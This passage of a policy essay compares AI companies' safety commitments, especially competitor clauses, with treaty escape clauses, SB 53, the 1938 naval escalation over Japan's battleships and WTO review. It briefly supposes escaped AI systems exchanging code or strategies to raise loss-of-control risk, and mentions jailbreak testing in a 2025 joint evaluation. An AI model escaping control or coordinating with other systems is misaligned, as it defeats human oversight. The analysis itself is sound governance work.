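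On 30 August 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, blaming Western threats and French tests. It carried out the first test two days later and dozens more over the next two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. Such a series takes months to prepare, and President Kennedy later accused the Soviet Union of preparing in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April.

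American officials said that the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium, but this is legally doubtful. The United States had declared itself free to test twenty months earlier, and the Soviet pledge contained a condition that France had arguably triggered by testing. But the French tests may have been more a pretext than a cause, since the first came a year and a half before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

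The pledges nevertheless held for nearly three years. Each government wanted to avoid being blamed for testing first, and for much of that time a treaty seemed possible. Promises that a party can withdraw at will can therefore restrain even bitter rivals for a while. The pledges' main weaknesses are also found in company policies. Each side had written its own condition, a newcomer outside the arrangement could upset it, and a side that planned to leave could prepare while the others waited. In 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required three months' notice of withdrawal.

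### When a public declaration binds a state

A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand took France to the ICJ over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, which were spreading radioactive fallout. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to appear. The court asked France to avoid tests that caused fallout on the two countries' territory while the case was pending, but France kept testing. During 1974, the French president and his ministers said publicly several times that that summer's atmospheric tests would be its last.

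In December 1974 the court ruled, by nine votes to six, that these statements had legally bound France. The two countries already had what they were asking for, so the court had nothing left to decide. The court held that a public declaration creates an obligation if the state making it intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the declaration, reply to it or offer anything in return. The court added that France's promise did not carry an implied "arbitrary power of reconsideration".

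Eisenhower's statement of December 1959 would fail this test, because he said outright that the United States was free to resume testing. The court also warned that judges should read such declarations narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action. France benefited from this in 1995, when it announced new underground tests and New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

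The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, later drew up principles for declarations of this kind. Under its 2006 text, a state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far others have relied on the declaration, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

The dispute over Anthropic involves much the same points. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment", which suggests an intention to be bound, and critics say that people relied on it. But the policy had provided for its own revision from the start. Version 3.4 calls itself a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", which makes it hard to infer a binding promise. If a state had issued the earlier versions, a lawyer could at least have argued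 that the state was not free to drop them. The rule applies only to states, however, so anyone who wants to enforce a company's commitment has to rely on national law.

### What ordinary law adds for companies

Contract law does little to stop a company from changing its safety policy. In American law a contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, but a company that publishes a safety policy receives no promise in return. Courts also treat a promise as illusory if the speaker can withdraw it at will, and an illusory promise cannot support a contract. A person who suffered a loss by reasonably relying on a promise can sometimes recover without a contract, but the reliance is harder to defend if the document warned that it might change. A company could avoid these problems by writing its safety commitments into agreements with customers or investors, who could then sue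 if it broke them.

Consumer-protection law covers some public promises that are not contracts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and has done so over policy changes. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It rented the information to marketers anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to permit this. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair, and the company settled. The case suggests that a company's right to revise its policy does not excuse every revision. But Gateway's customers had already handed over their data in return for the old promise. A user of an AI model would find it harder to show a comparable loss when a company loosens its plans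 for future models.

Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about matters important to an investment, so a company that claimed to have safeguards it had never built could be liable. Statements about values and intentions carry much less legal risk. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after an investigation found that he had violated the company's published standards of conduct. The court considered such a code inherently aspirational, so publishing it did not amount to a claim that everyone at the company obeyed it.

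These laws mainly require a company to be truthful about what it is doing now, and rarely require it to keep a policy it has openly decided to change.

### California's SB 53

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

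Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model. The company is therefore legally bound by its description of its own practices, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company, including the freedom to change it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not need anyone's approval, and the statute does not set a standard for the justification or require notice before the change takes effect. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on timing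 because it commits the company to publishing changes no later than the date they take effect.

SB 53 therefore holds a company to its framework only until the company changes it. This is still more binding than a voluntary policy, because a developer that quietly ignored its framework while leaving the text in place would break the law. To depart from the framework, it has to amend the document and explain the change publicly. A separate provision forbids any frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. That provision could also cover claims in a voluntary safety policy, since it is not limited to the legally required framework.

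The statute's definition of catastrophic risk is also relevant to competitor clauses. It excludes the risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". The law uses "foundation model" to mean a general-purpose AI model, so a company cannot use this exclusion by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would give the same dangerous answer. However, the definition does not prohibit competitor clauses. A developer could put one in its framework, and lowering a safeguard as the clause allowed would then count as compliance.

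### Two sets of documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each meet their legal duties through a document separate from their voluntary safety policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and said that the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain its voluntary policy. It welcomed the law because companies could no longer abandon such practices "quietly" as their models improved or competition grew. Two months later it dropped its commitment to pause. This didn't contradict its earlier statement, because it made the change publicly and explained its reasons at length. But the commitment was in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, while SB 53's duties to comply with a framework and justify changes to it apply to the Frontier Compliance Framework.

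OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which counts as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced that its *Preparedness Framework* would remain the foundation of its approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

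OpenAI's competitor clause does not appear in the binding document. Under that document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it sufficiently, with no exception for what rivals have done. A model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so newer models from competitors cannot raise that baseline.

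If a rival released a dangerous model and OpenAI relaxed a safeguard under the marginal risk section of its *Preparedness Framework*, the remaining risk would still have to be acceptable under its binding *Frontier Governance Framework*. If it was not, OpenAI would have to hold the model back or change that framework. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its justification for them within 30 days.

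The protection is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, with advice from the same Safety Advisory Group that considers rivals' models under the *Preparedness Framework*. The separation also means that SB 53's duty to comply does not cover OpenAI's promises to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously and to announce any adjustment, since those promises are in the voluntary document too.

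It is less clear how Anthropic's two documents fit together. Anthropic describes its compliance framework as covering risk tiers, safeguards, model weight protection and safety incident response, and does not mention competitors. The commitments in Appendix A belong to the voluntary policy. If they appear only there, the framework that California requires Anthropic to follow includes neither its promise to delay when it has a clear lead nor its freedom to proceed when it does not.

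### A government above the company

A company's promise can be made stronger than a state's in one respect, because a government can bind the company without its consent. The parties to the NPT have no legislature above them that could forbid them to leave or lengthen their three-month notice period against their will. California's lawmakers found that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was too uneven to protect the public. They then made the practice compulsory for every large developer, including any that had never volunteered. They could also require a company to give notice or get a regulator's approval before weakening its framework. A company can lobby against such a law or challenge it in court, but it cannot withdraw from it by giving notice.

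Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if outside bodies decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps. He writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back. Such a requirement would also ease the fear behind competitor clauses, because it would apply to the company's rivals in the same jurisdiction.

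Lawmakers can loosen a commitment as well as tighten it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It also has limited reach over foreign developers, so a company that worries mainly about a rival abroad would still need an agreement between governments.

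## Establishing what a rival has done

A company that relies on a competitor clause is making a claim about another company. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic's duties to delay depend on clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that safety policies do not explain how companies would make these assessments. They divide the task into three steps, in which the company decides whether the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. A mistake at any step could lead the company to drop protections that were still useful.

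### Whether the model has crossed a threshold

Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have passed a safety threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. It explained that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model gets closer to a threshold. With the same caution, a company with a competitor clause would keep its safeguards until the rival's status was clear.

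A good test of a model requires extensive access. OpenAI tests its own models using versions that almost never refuse a request, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. Even then, it treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. A company testing a rival's public model would run into refusals, and a poor result might only show that the refusals work. It could not test a model the rival had not released.

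The company could instead rely on what the rival publishes, but press releases and technical reports may omit tests, use different benchmarks or exaggerate. Williams and colleagues worry most that a company will overestimate a rival's model and lower its own safeguards as a result. The same error would weaken Anthropic's Appendix A, because a company that wrongly believes a rival is close behind will conclude that it has no clear lead and therefore no duty to delay. Competitive pressure may encourage companies to overestimate their rivals.

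### Whether its safeguards are weaker

The danger at the second step is underestimating the rival's safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards confidential for commercial or security reasons, and others are hard to detect from a model's answers. OpenAI, for example, lists monitoring users and restricting access among its possible protections against misuse. An outside tester who obtained a dangerous answer might not learn that the developer had flagged the account and was about to close it.

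Two companies can also achieve similar protection by different methods, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs or training the model to refuse. A list of the measures a rival lacks therefore does not show that its model is less safe. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to be able to compare them reliably with a rival's.

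### Whether total risk would stay the same

Even when a company is right about what its rival has done, it must still take the hardest step, which is judging whether that justifies lowering its own safeguard. The argument for lowering it is strongest where malicious people could already get the same help from the rival's model. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for this argument to hold. Malicious people must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A would-be terrorist may know only the most famous chatbot, or may lack the skill and computing power to run a less guarded model.

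Someone could misuse models in combination because they have different strengths. They could ask a capable model with strong safeguards innocent-looking technical questions, and use a weaker model with few safeguards for the openly harmful steps. Relaxing the capable model's safeguards would help that person, even though a model with few safeguards was already available.

Other risks grow with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice or assists a suicide attempt, a second company that relaxes its safeguards puts its own users at risk, whatever its rival has done. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss-of-control event. Two such models would nearly double the risk, to 1.99 per cent if the chances were independent. The risk could rise further if escaped systems exchanged code or strategies.

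The companies' reasoning therefore fits a fairly narrow case, in which informed and skilled people could get equivalent help elsewhere. It applies poorly to accidents and loss of control. A company would also have to decide how large an increase in risk counts as "meaningful", as OpenAI's clause puts it, and OpenAI has not set a figure.

### What states can see

Governments often have better evidence for the triggers in their treaties than companies have for the triggers in their safety policies. The table compares two common treaty cases with what a company can learn about a rival's model.

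| Subject | Main evidence | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A surge in imports | Customs records held by the importing government | Whether the imports caused the injury |
| Missile numbers | Satellite images and agreed inspections | How many warheads each missile carries, unless inspectors may check |
| A closed model | Its public answers and the developer's own reports | Training, internal monitoring and unreleased versions |
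| An open-weight model | Tests on a downloaded copy | Some details of training, and who is using it |

A government that suspects an import surge can count the goods at its own border without the exporter's help, though the dispute over fur felt hats shows that the figures may not settle whether the imports caused serious injury. Missiles are on the other side's territory, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated ways of seeing them. Their 1972 arms control agreements relied on satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal weapons in ways that impeded verification. New START, signed in 2010, also allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

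AI companies have no equivalent right to inspect one another. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture does not show what the developer is training there or how it will protect the trained model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the main exception. A competitor can test one as thoroughly as it likes, including after removing the model's refusals. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice appears to let companies use open models as a baseline for security risks, though it is less clear whether this extends to safety risks. Direct testing largely takes care of the first two steps but not the third, because malicious users may still find the open model harder to use than a polished commercial product.

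### The joint evaluation of 2025

Companies can also agree to test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2025 and published their findings in August. Each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found the Claude models worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

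The exercise shows that direct competitors can cooperate on testing and publish unflattering results about each other. But it would not have provided enough evidence for a competitor clause. The tests mostly examined how the models tended to behave, which does not establish whether they had crossed a capability threshold. Both companies also relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run, while a competitor clause requires comparing the safeguards that users actually encounter. The tests did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released that same August.

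Both companies had also agreed to take part. A developer with very weak safeguards would have more reason to refuse, and its rivals would then have to decide how to interpret the refusal, as three governments had to in 1938.

### The London escalator clauses

The closest arms control precedent comes from two naval treaties signed in London. Their "escalator clauses" let the parties build more or larger warships if a country not bound by the limits did so.

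NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the text of the London Naval Treaty, signed on 22 April 1930. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not join that part of the treaty. Under Article 21, a party could exceed its limits if, "in the opinion of that Party", new construction by a country not bound by them materially affected its national security. It had to tell the other parties how large an increase it proposed and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase.

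Britain invoked this clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of extra destroyers in service. Japan proposed taking part of the increase in submarines instead, and the United States objected. Japan then invoked the clause itself to keep 15,000 tons of over-age submarines, according to *NAVAL FREEDOM*, a January 1937 New Zealand newspaper report archived on Papers Past. One party's use of the clause had led to another's within months, although both cases involved old ships and the treaty was about to expire.

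The second treaty, signed on 25 March 1936, had a different kind of trigger. Japan had walked out of the negotiations in January, leaving the United States, Britain and France as the main parties. They limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches, but the gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not agreed to the lower figure by 1 April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the 16-inch limit applied.

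The escalator clause, Article 25, is reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It applied if a country outside the treaty had "authorised, constructed or acquired" a ship that broke the limits. The existence of such a ship was a matter of fact, but a party could then depart from the limits as far as it thought its security required. It first had to notify the other parties of the planned departure and its reasons, consult them on keeping the departure small, and wait three months.

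The parties had good information about one another. Each had to announce its building programme every year and, at least four months before laying a keel, send the others the ship's displacement, dimensions, speed and guns. Japan had not accepted the treaty's limits and did not have to report any of this, yet the escalator clause depended on what Japan built. A company's competitor clause has the same weakness if the developers most likely to trigger it are those least willing to publish.

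### Japan's secret battleships

By early 1938 there were many reports that Japan was building beyond the limits. The US naval attaché in Tokyo reported in January that Japan had two battleships under construction, both considerably larger than 35,000 tons. An essay by NavWeaps on wartime intelligence records that the British, French and German attachés estimated 45,000 tons and the Italian 46,000. The Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed 35,000.

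On 5 February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan for information and assurances about its plans. They warned that without assurances they would have to treat the reports as authentic. On 12 February Japan refused the request and turned down talks on future limits, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 February 1938 vol 331 c1515*, 1938). Japan objected that withholding information did not prove it was building the reported ships.

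This was a fair point, and Japan had another explanation for its silence. Japanese naval circles defended secrecy as indispensable to a country with a weaker navy, according to *NAVY STRENGTH*, a newspaper report from that April on Papers Past. An AI company might also refuse to describe its safeguards because it wants to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers.

Not all three governments found the evidence convincing. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting in London on 1 March at which the French representative said that France could not "ascertain with certainty" that Japan was building ships outside the limits. The British had meanwhile told the Japanese ambassador which assurances might make escalation unnecessary, though they did not expect much to come of it. Japan would have to state that it was not building such ships and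 had no present intention of doing so, give maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and warn of any change.

A week later the US Secretary of State, Hull (1938), acknowledged in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship outside the limits, which he thought was a serious objection to using Article 25. His government would have preferred Article 26. That article covered other changes of circumstance that a party believed affected its security, although its text mentioned only changes to that year's building programme. According to the British admiral Lord Chatfield, the American delegation had supplied the wording of Article 25.

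The United States conceded the choice of article later in March. Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, suggested explaining that Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports. This explanation treated the lack of disclosure as the evidence that the clause required. The United States and Britain invoked the clause at the end of March. France would invoke it only if another European power exceeded the limit.

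The consultations then turned to whether to set a new tonnage limit and how high it should be. Washington at first wanted no limit. On 12 April Kennedy reported, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, that Britain thought even a high limit was better than none and that France feared an open-ended escape would encourage its neighbours to build. Hull eventually agreed to a limit, but would accept nothing below 45,000 tons.

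On 30 June 1938 the three governments signed a protocol that raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938) records the announcement to Parliament. Germany signed similar terms with Britain the same day. Britain said that for the time being it would build nothing above 40,000 tons, and hoped the other European powers would do the same.

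The suspicion was correct. Japan had laid the keel of the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, three months before the inquiry, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020). But the ship was far larger than most of the attachés had guessed. Wikipedia lists the *Yamato* class with 18.1-inch main guns and a displacement of 65,027 metric tons, or about 64,000 of the treaty's tons. Even if the displacement figure includes some fuel, which the treaty's measure left out, the ship was well above both the old limit and the new one.

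The United States took years to discover this. Japan labelled the guns "special type 40 cm" to make them look like 16-inch weapons. According to Weapons and Warfare, the true figures were discovered after the war, but NavWeaps disputes this. Photographs taken in February 1944 led American analysts to estimate at least 60,000 tons and 18-inch guns, although the ship-design experts they consulted thought such a vessel impractical. That August, a US naval intelligence bulletin still listed the *Yamato* at 40,000 tons.

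In 1938 the governments correctly concluded that Japan had exceeded the treaty's limits, which was all Article 25 required them to establish, but they badly misjudged by how much. OpenAI's clause requires the company to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so it has to know roughly how strong the rival's are. Evidence only as good as the governments had in 1938 would not be enough to establish that.

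Japan's silence was useful evidence because it added to independent reports, followed a direct question, and came after Britain had explained what would settle the matter. Silence alone would be a poor trigger for a competitor clause, since most developers keep some safeguards confidential, so a company could always find a rival that had not disclosed enough.

### How many rivals a clause covers

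In 1938 a single country outside the treaty was enough to release the parties from their limits. OpenAI's clause also needs only one rival, so it becomes easier to satisfy by mistake as the number of developers grows. If a company checks ten rivals and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding each one unsafe, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent, assuming the errors are independent.

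The second scenario in Anthropic's Appendix A has the opposite problem, because the duty to match competitors' safety measures depends on strong evidence about every competitor near the frontier. If each of five such competitors had an independent 80 per cent chance of providing that evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Each additional competitor lowers the odds, even if all of them are careful.

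The missing evidence could come from a developer abroad that publishes little and has no reason to help an American company. That developer's silence would be enough to keep Anthropic's commitment inactive. Japan was similarly silent in 1938, but the treaty parties had to assert that it had exceeded the limits before they could escape them.

Anthropic hopes its commitments will help prevent a race to the bottom to the extent that other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety. A narrower trigger might be easier to use, such as a promise to match the safeguards of named competitors that together account for most of the frontier, even if one other developer remained opaque. Anthropic would then face some risk of being undercut, which the present wording avoids.

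### How standards could erode

Williams and colleagues warn that one careless developer could trigger several competitor clauses at once. This could happen even if every company assessed its rivals perfectly, and the least responsible company would then in effect set the standard for everyone.

The decline could also be gradual. If ten successive decisions each raised total risk by 2 per cent, the total would be about 22 per cent higher, though no company would have made a change large enough to cause alarm. Unless a regulator or another body tracks the total, the increase may go unnoticed.

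The naval case partly supports the worry about a chain reaction. Japan's conduct led to a higher limit for several other navies, including Germany's, which had its own agreement with Britain. But the consultations also produced a new ceiling, although the United States had wanted none. Companies that use competitor clauses separately have no similar consultations in which to agree where the reductions in safeguards should stop.

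Anthropic replies with the argument it gave for its rewrite, that pausing alone can make the world less safe. Whether this justifies weaker safeguards depends partly on how many users would leave for a less careful company. If two companies have 100 users each, and the careful company's model carries one unit of risk per user while its rival's carries three, total risk is 400 units. If the careful company weakens its safeguards, raising its risk to two units per user, and keeps all its users, the total rises to 500. If it keeps its safeguards instead, each user who moves to the rival adds two units, so more than half its users would have to move before the total passed 500.

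This simple model leaves out misuse, loss of control and the value of the careful company's research. But it suggests that the reply is more persuasive for a long pause, during which a company could lose much of its market, than for a filter that most users never notice. Strong safeguards may also attract customers, as Williams and colleagues point out. The reply does not avoid the problem of evidence, because anyone who makes it still needs to know how dangerous the rival's AI model is.

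### Evidence that could work for companies

The London system's exchange of information is a better model for AI companies than its escalator clause. Each member navy knew what the others planned to build before work began, so none had to guess. AI developers could publish comparable details about their models and safeguards, or show confidential ones to an outside reviewer who would then publish a conclusion.

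Anthropic already has a limited version of this. It must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information important for judging the overall risk. The reviewers see an almost complete version and publish their views on Anthropic's reasoning. If competitors did the same, each could learn something about the others' safeguards without seeing their secrets. A developer that refused would remain as hard to assess as Japan was.

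Evidence about a closed model also goes out of date faster than evidence about a ship. A battleship's size is largely fixed once builders lay the keel, whereas a developer can strengthen or remove a filter overnight. A company that lowered its safeguards because of a rival would have to keep checking that the rival's were still weaker.

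## Who rules on whether the clause was properly used

Someone has to decide whether a company's evidence about a rival justifies using its competitor clause. Under trade rules, the government that wants to suspend its obligations decides first, and a panel can later find that it was wrong. Under most arms control treaties, the withdrawing state decides for itself whether withdrawal is justified but must explain its decision to the other parties. In AI companies, the executives who want to release a model usually also decide whether the safety policy allows it.

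### How trade panels review an escape

The United States divides even the first decision between two bodies. The International Trade Commission, an independent agency, investigates whether imports have caused or threaten serious injury to a domestic industry. Its six commissioners serve nine-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If the commission finds no injury, the president cannot use the safeguards law to protect the industry.

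Other WTO members can then challenge the measure. If consultations fail, the complaining government can have a panel appointed, normally of three trade experts. The panel reviews whether the national authorities considered all the relevant facts and gave a reasoned and adequate explanation of how those facts supported the measure. It does not investigate the industry again. The explanation must appear in the authorities' published report, so the government cannot give the panel a new one.

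Governments have nevertheless lost most of the safeguard cases brought against them. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many steel products, and the European Union, Japan, China and five other members complained. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, ruled against the United States in November 2003. It found that the American authorities had not adequately explained how unforeseen developments had increased imports of each product. Imports of some products had been falling by the end of the period studied. The authorities had also counted Canadian and Mexican steel when measuring the injury, although the tariffs exempted it. Bush lifted the tariffs in December, when the EU was preparing to retaliate.

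A reviewer could apply the same standard to OpenAI's competitor clause without testing the rival's model. The reviewer would check whether OpenAI had considered the available evidence and explained why that evidence justified lowering a particular safeguard by a particular amount.

The trade system's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can keep a panel's report from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. China did this in 2021 after a panel rejected its complaint about American safeguard tariffs on solar panels. The EU, China, Japan and other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. Even when a case stalls on appeal, the panel has already published an outside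 opinion on the government's evidence. No AI company's policy guarantees such an opinion when the company uses a competitor clause.

### Self-judging clauses

The GATT also lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including a war or other emergency in international relations. Some governments have tried to stop judges from reviewing the use of this exception. The United States has long argued that only the member using the exception can judge whether it applies.

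A panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. It held that it could determine whether an emergency existed, but that Russia could decide what its security required, as long as it acted in good faith and its measures were plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won. In December 2022 other panels ruled against the United States, which had relied on the same exception to defend its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

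In 2008, the ICJ ruled on a case involving a self-judging clause. Djibouti had asked France for the file on the death of a French judge in Djibouti. A treaty between the two countries let either refuse such a request if it considered that helping would harm its essential interests, but required it to give reasons. The court left the judgement about France's interests to France, subject to good faith, but found that France had broken the treaty by refusing without giving reasons. It explained that reasons let the refusing state show its good faith and may let the other state change its request.

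Arms control treaties seldom give a court the power to enforce even this much. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had a commission where the United States and Russia could discuss suspected violations, but it could not rule on them. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and in January 2019 displayed what it said was equipment from the missile and insisted that the missile's range was within the treaty's limits. In February the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, citing the missile.

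No judge decided who was right. But the American accusation was specific enough for Russia to answer and for other governments to compare with their own intelligence, and the NATO allies had publicly endorsed it two months before the notice. The duty to give reasons is most useful when the audience has some independent way to check them.

### OpenAI's decision path

OpenAI does not name a separate decision-maker for the marginal risk section of its *Preparedness Framework*, so its ordinary procedure presumably applies. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

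The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it. Like the US trade commission, the group finds facts, but it cannot stop the decision as the commission can.

A committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions, but the committee does not have to review a decision before it takes effect. If leadership concluded that a rival's safeguards were weaker and relaxed the company's own, the board might not examine the evidence until after the model was released.

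Outsiders take part when OpenAI asks them to. The advisory group may seek an independent expert opinion, and OpenAI arranges outside testing if it considers testing warranted and good testers are available. Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations, which OpenAI itself investigates.

### Anthropic's decision path

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release should go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it.

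The board and the trust must approve a decision if the argument about rivals plays a "major role" in it, but Anthropic does not specify who determines whether it does. The chief executive and the officer probably decide this first, and they could avoid needing approval by treating rivals' models as a minor consideration. The board and the trust would still see the report and could object.

Appendix A has no approval step of its own. If the executives conclude that Anthropic has no clear lead, the duty to delay never arises, so they have no exception to put to the board. This also follows from reversing the rule and the exception. The most important judgement about competitors may be a finding that a commitment does not apply, which is harder for anyone else to notice and dispute than a request for an exemption.

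Anthropic has also judged its own compliance. In October 2024 it disclosed that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, since outsiders might never have discovered these lapses. But Anthropic itself decided that all the lapses it had found posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six.

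Anthropic later revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but in May 2026 Anthropic changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic then reported that its models might give threat actors significant help but did not meet the new threshold. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. That may be right, but a WTO member accused of misusing the GATT's escape clause could not redefine "serious injury" before the panel met.

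### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a Risk Report on a "highly capable" model is heavily redacted. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each declare that the redactions are serious enough to require a review. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. It had not requested a review of the August 2026 report. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the trust should at least request a review of the next report.

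Reviewers must have experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the public redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Apart from confidential information, they may publish anything, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

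The reviewers cannot block a decision, and their comments may arrive after it is made. Anthropic normally gives a report to the board and the trust once the chief executive and the officer have approved it. It sends the report to the reviewers within a week of doing so. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, but has not promised this.

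In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether the company's models could automate research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research.

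METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so the criticism seems to have had some effect. But the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already in use. A trade panel that found a government's explanation inadequate would rule against the measure, even if better evidence turned up later. METR, by contrast, could only publish its disagreement with Anthropic's reasoning.

The review also covered only one company, whereas a competitor clause requires a comparison of at least two. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a better starting point. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all agreed to take part and gave METR non-public information for its study of the risks from their internal use of AI. An assessor with that kind of access could make the comparison, at least among developers willing to take part.

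### Who can bring a complaint

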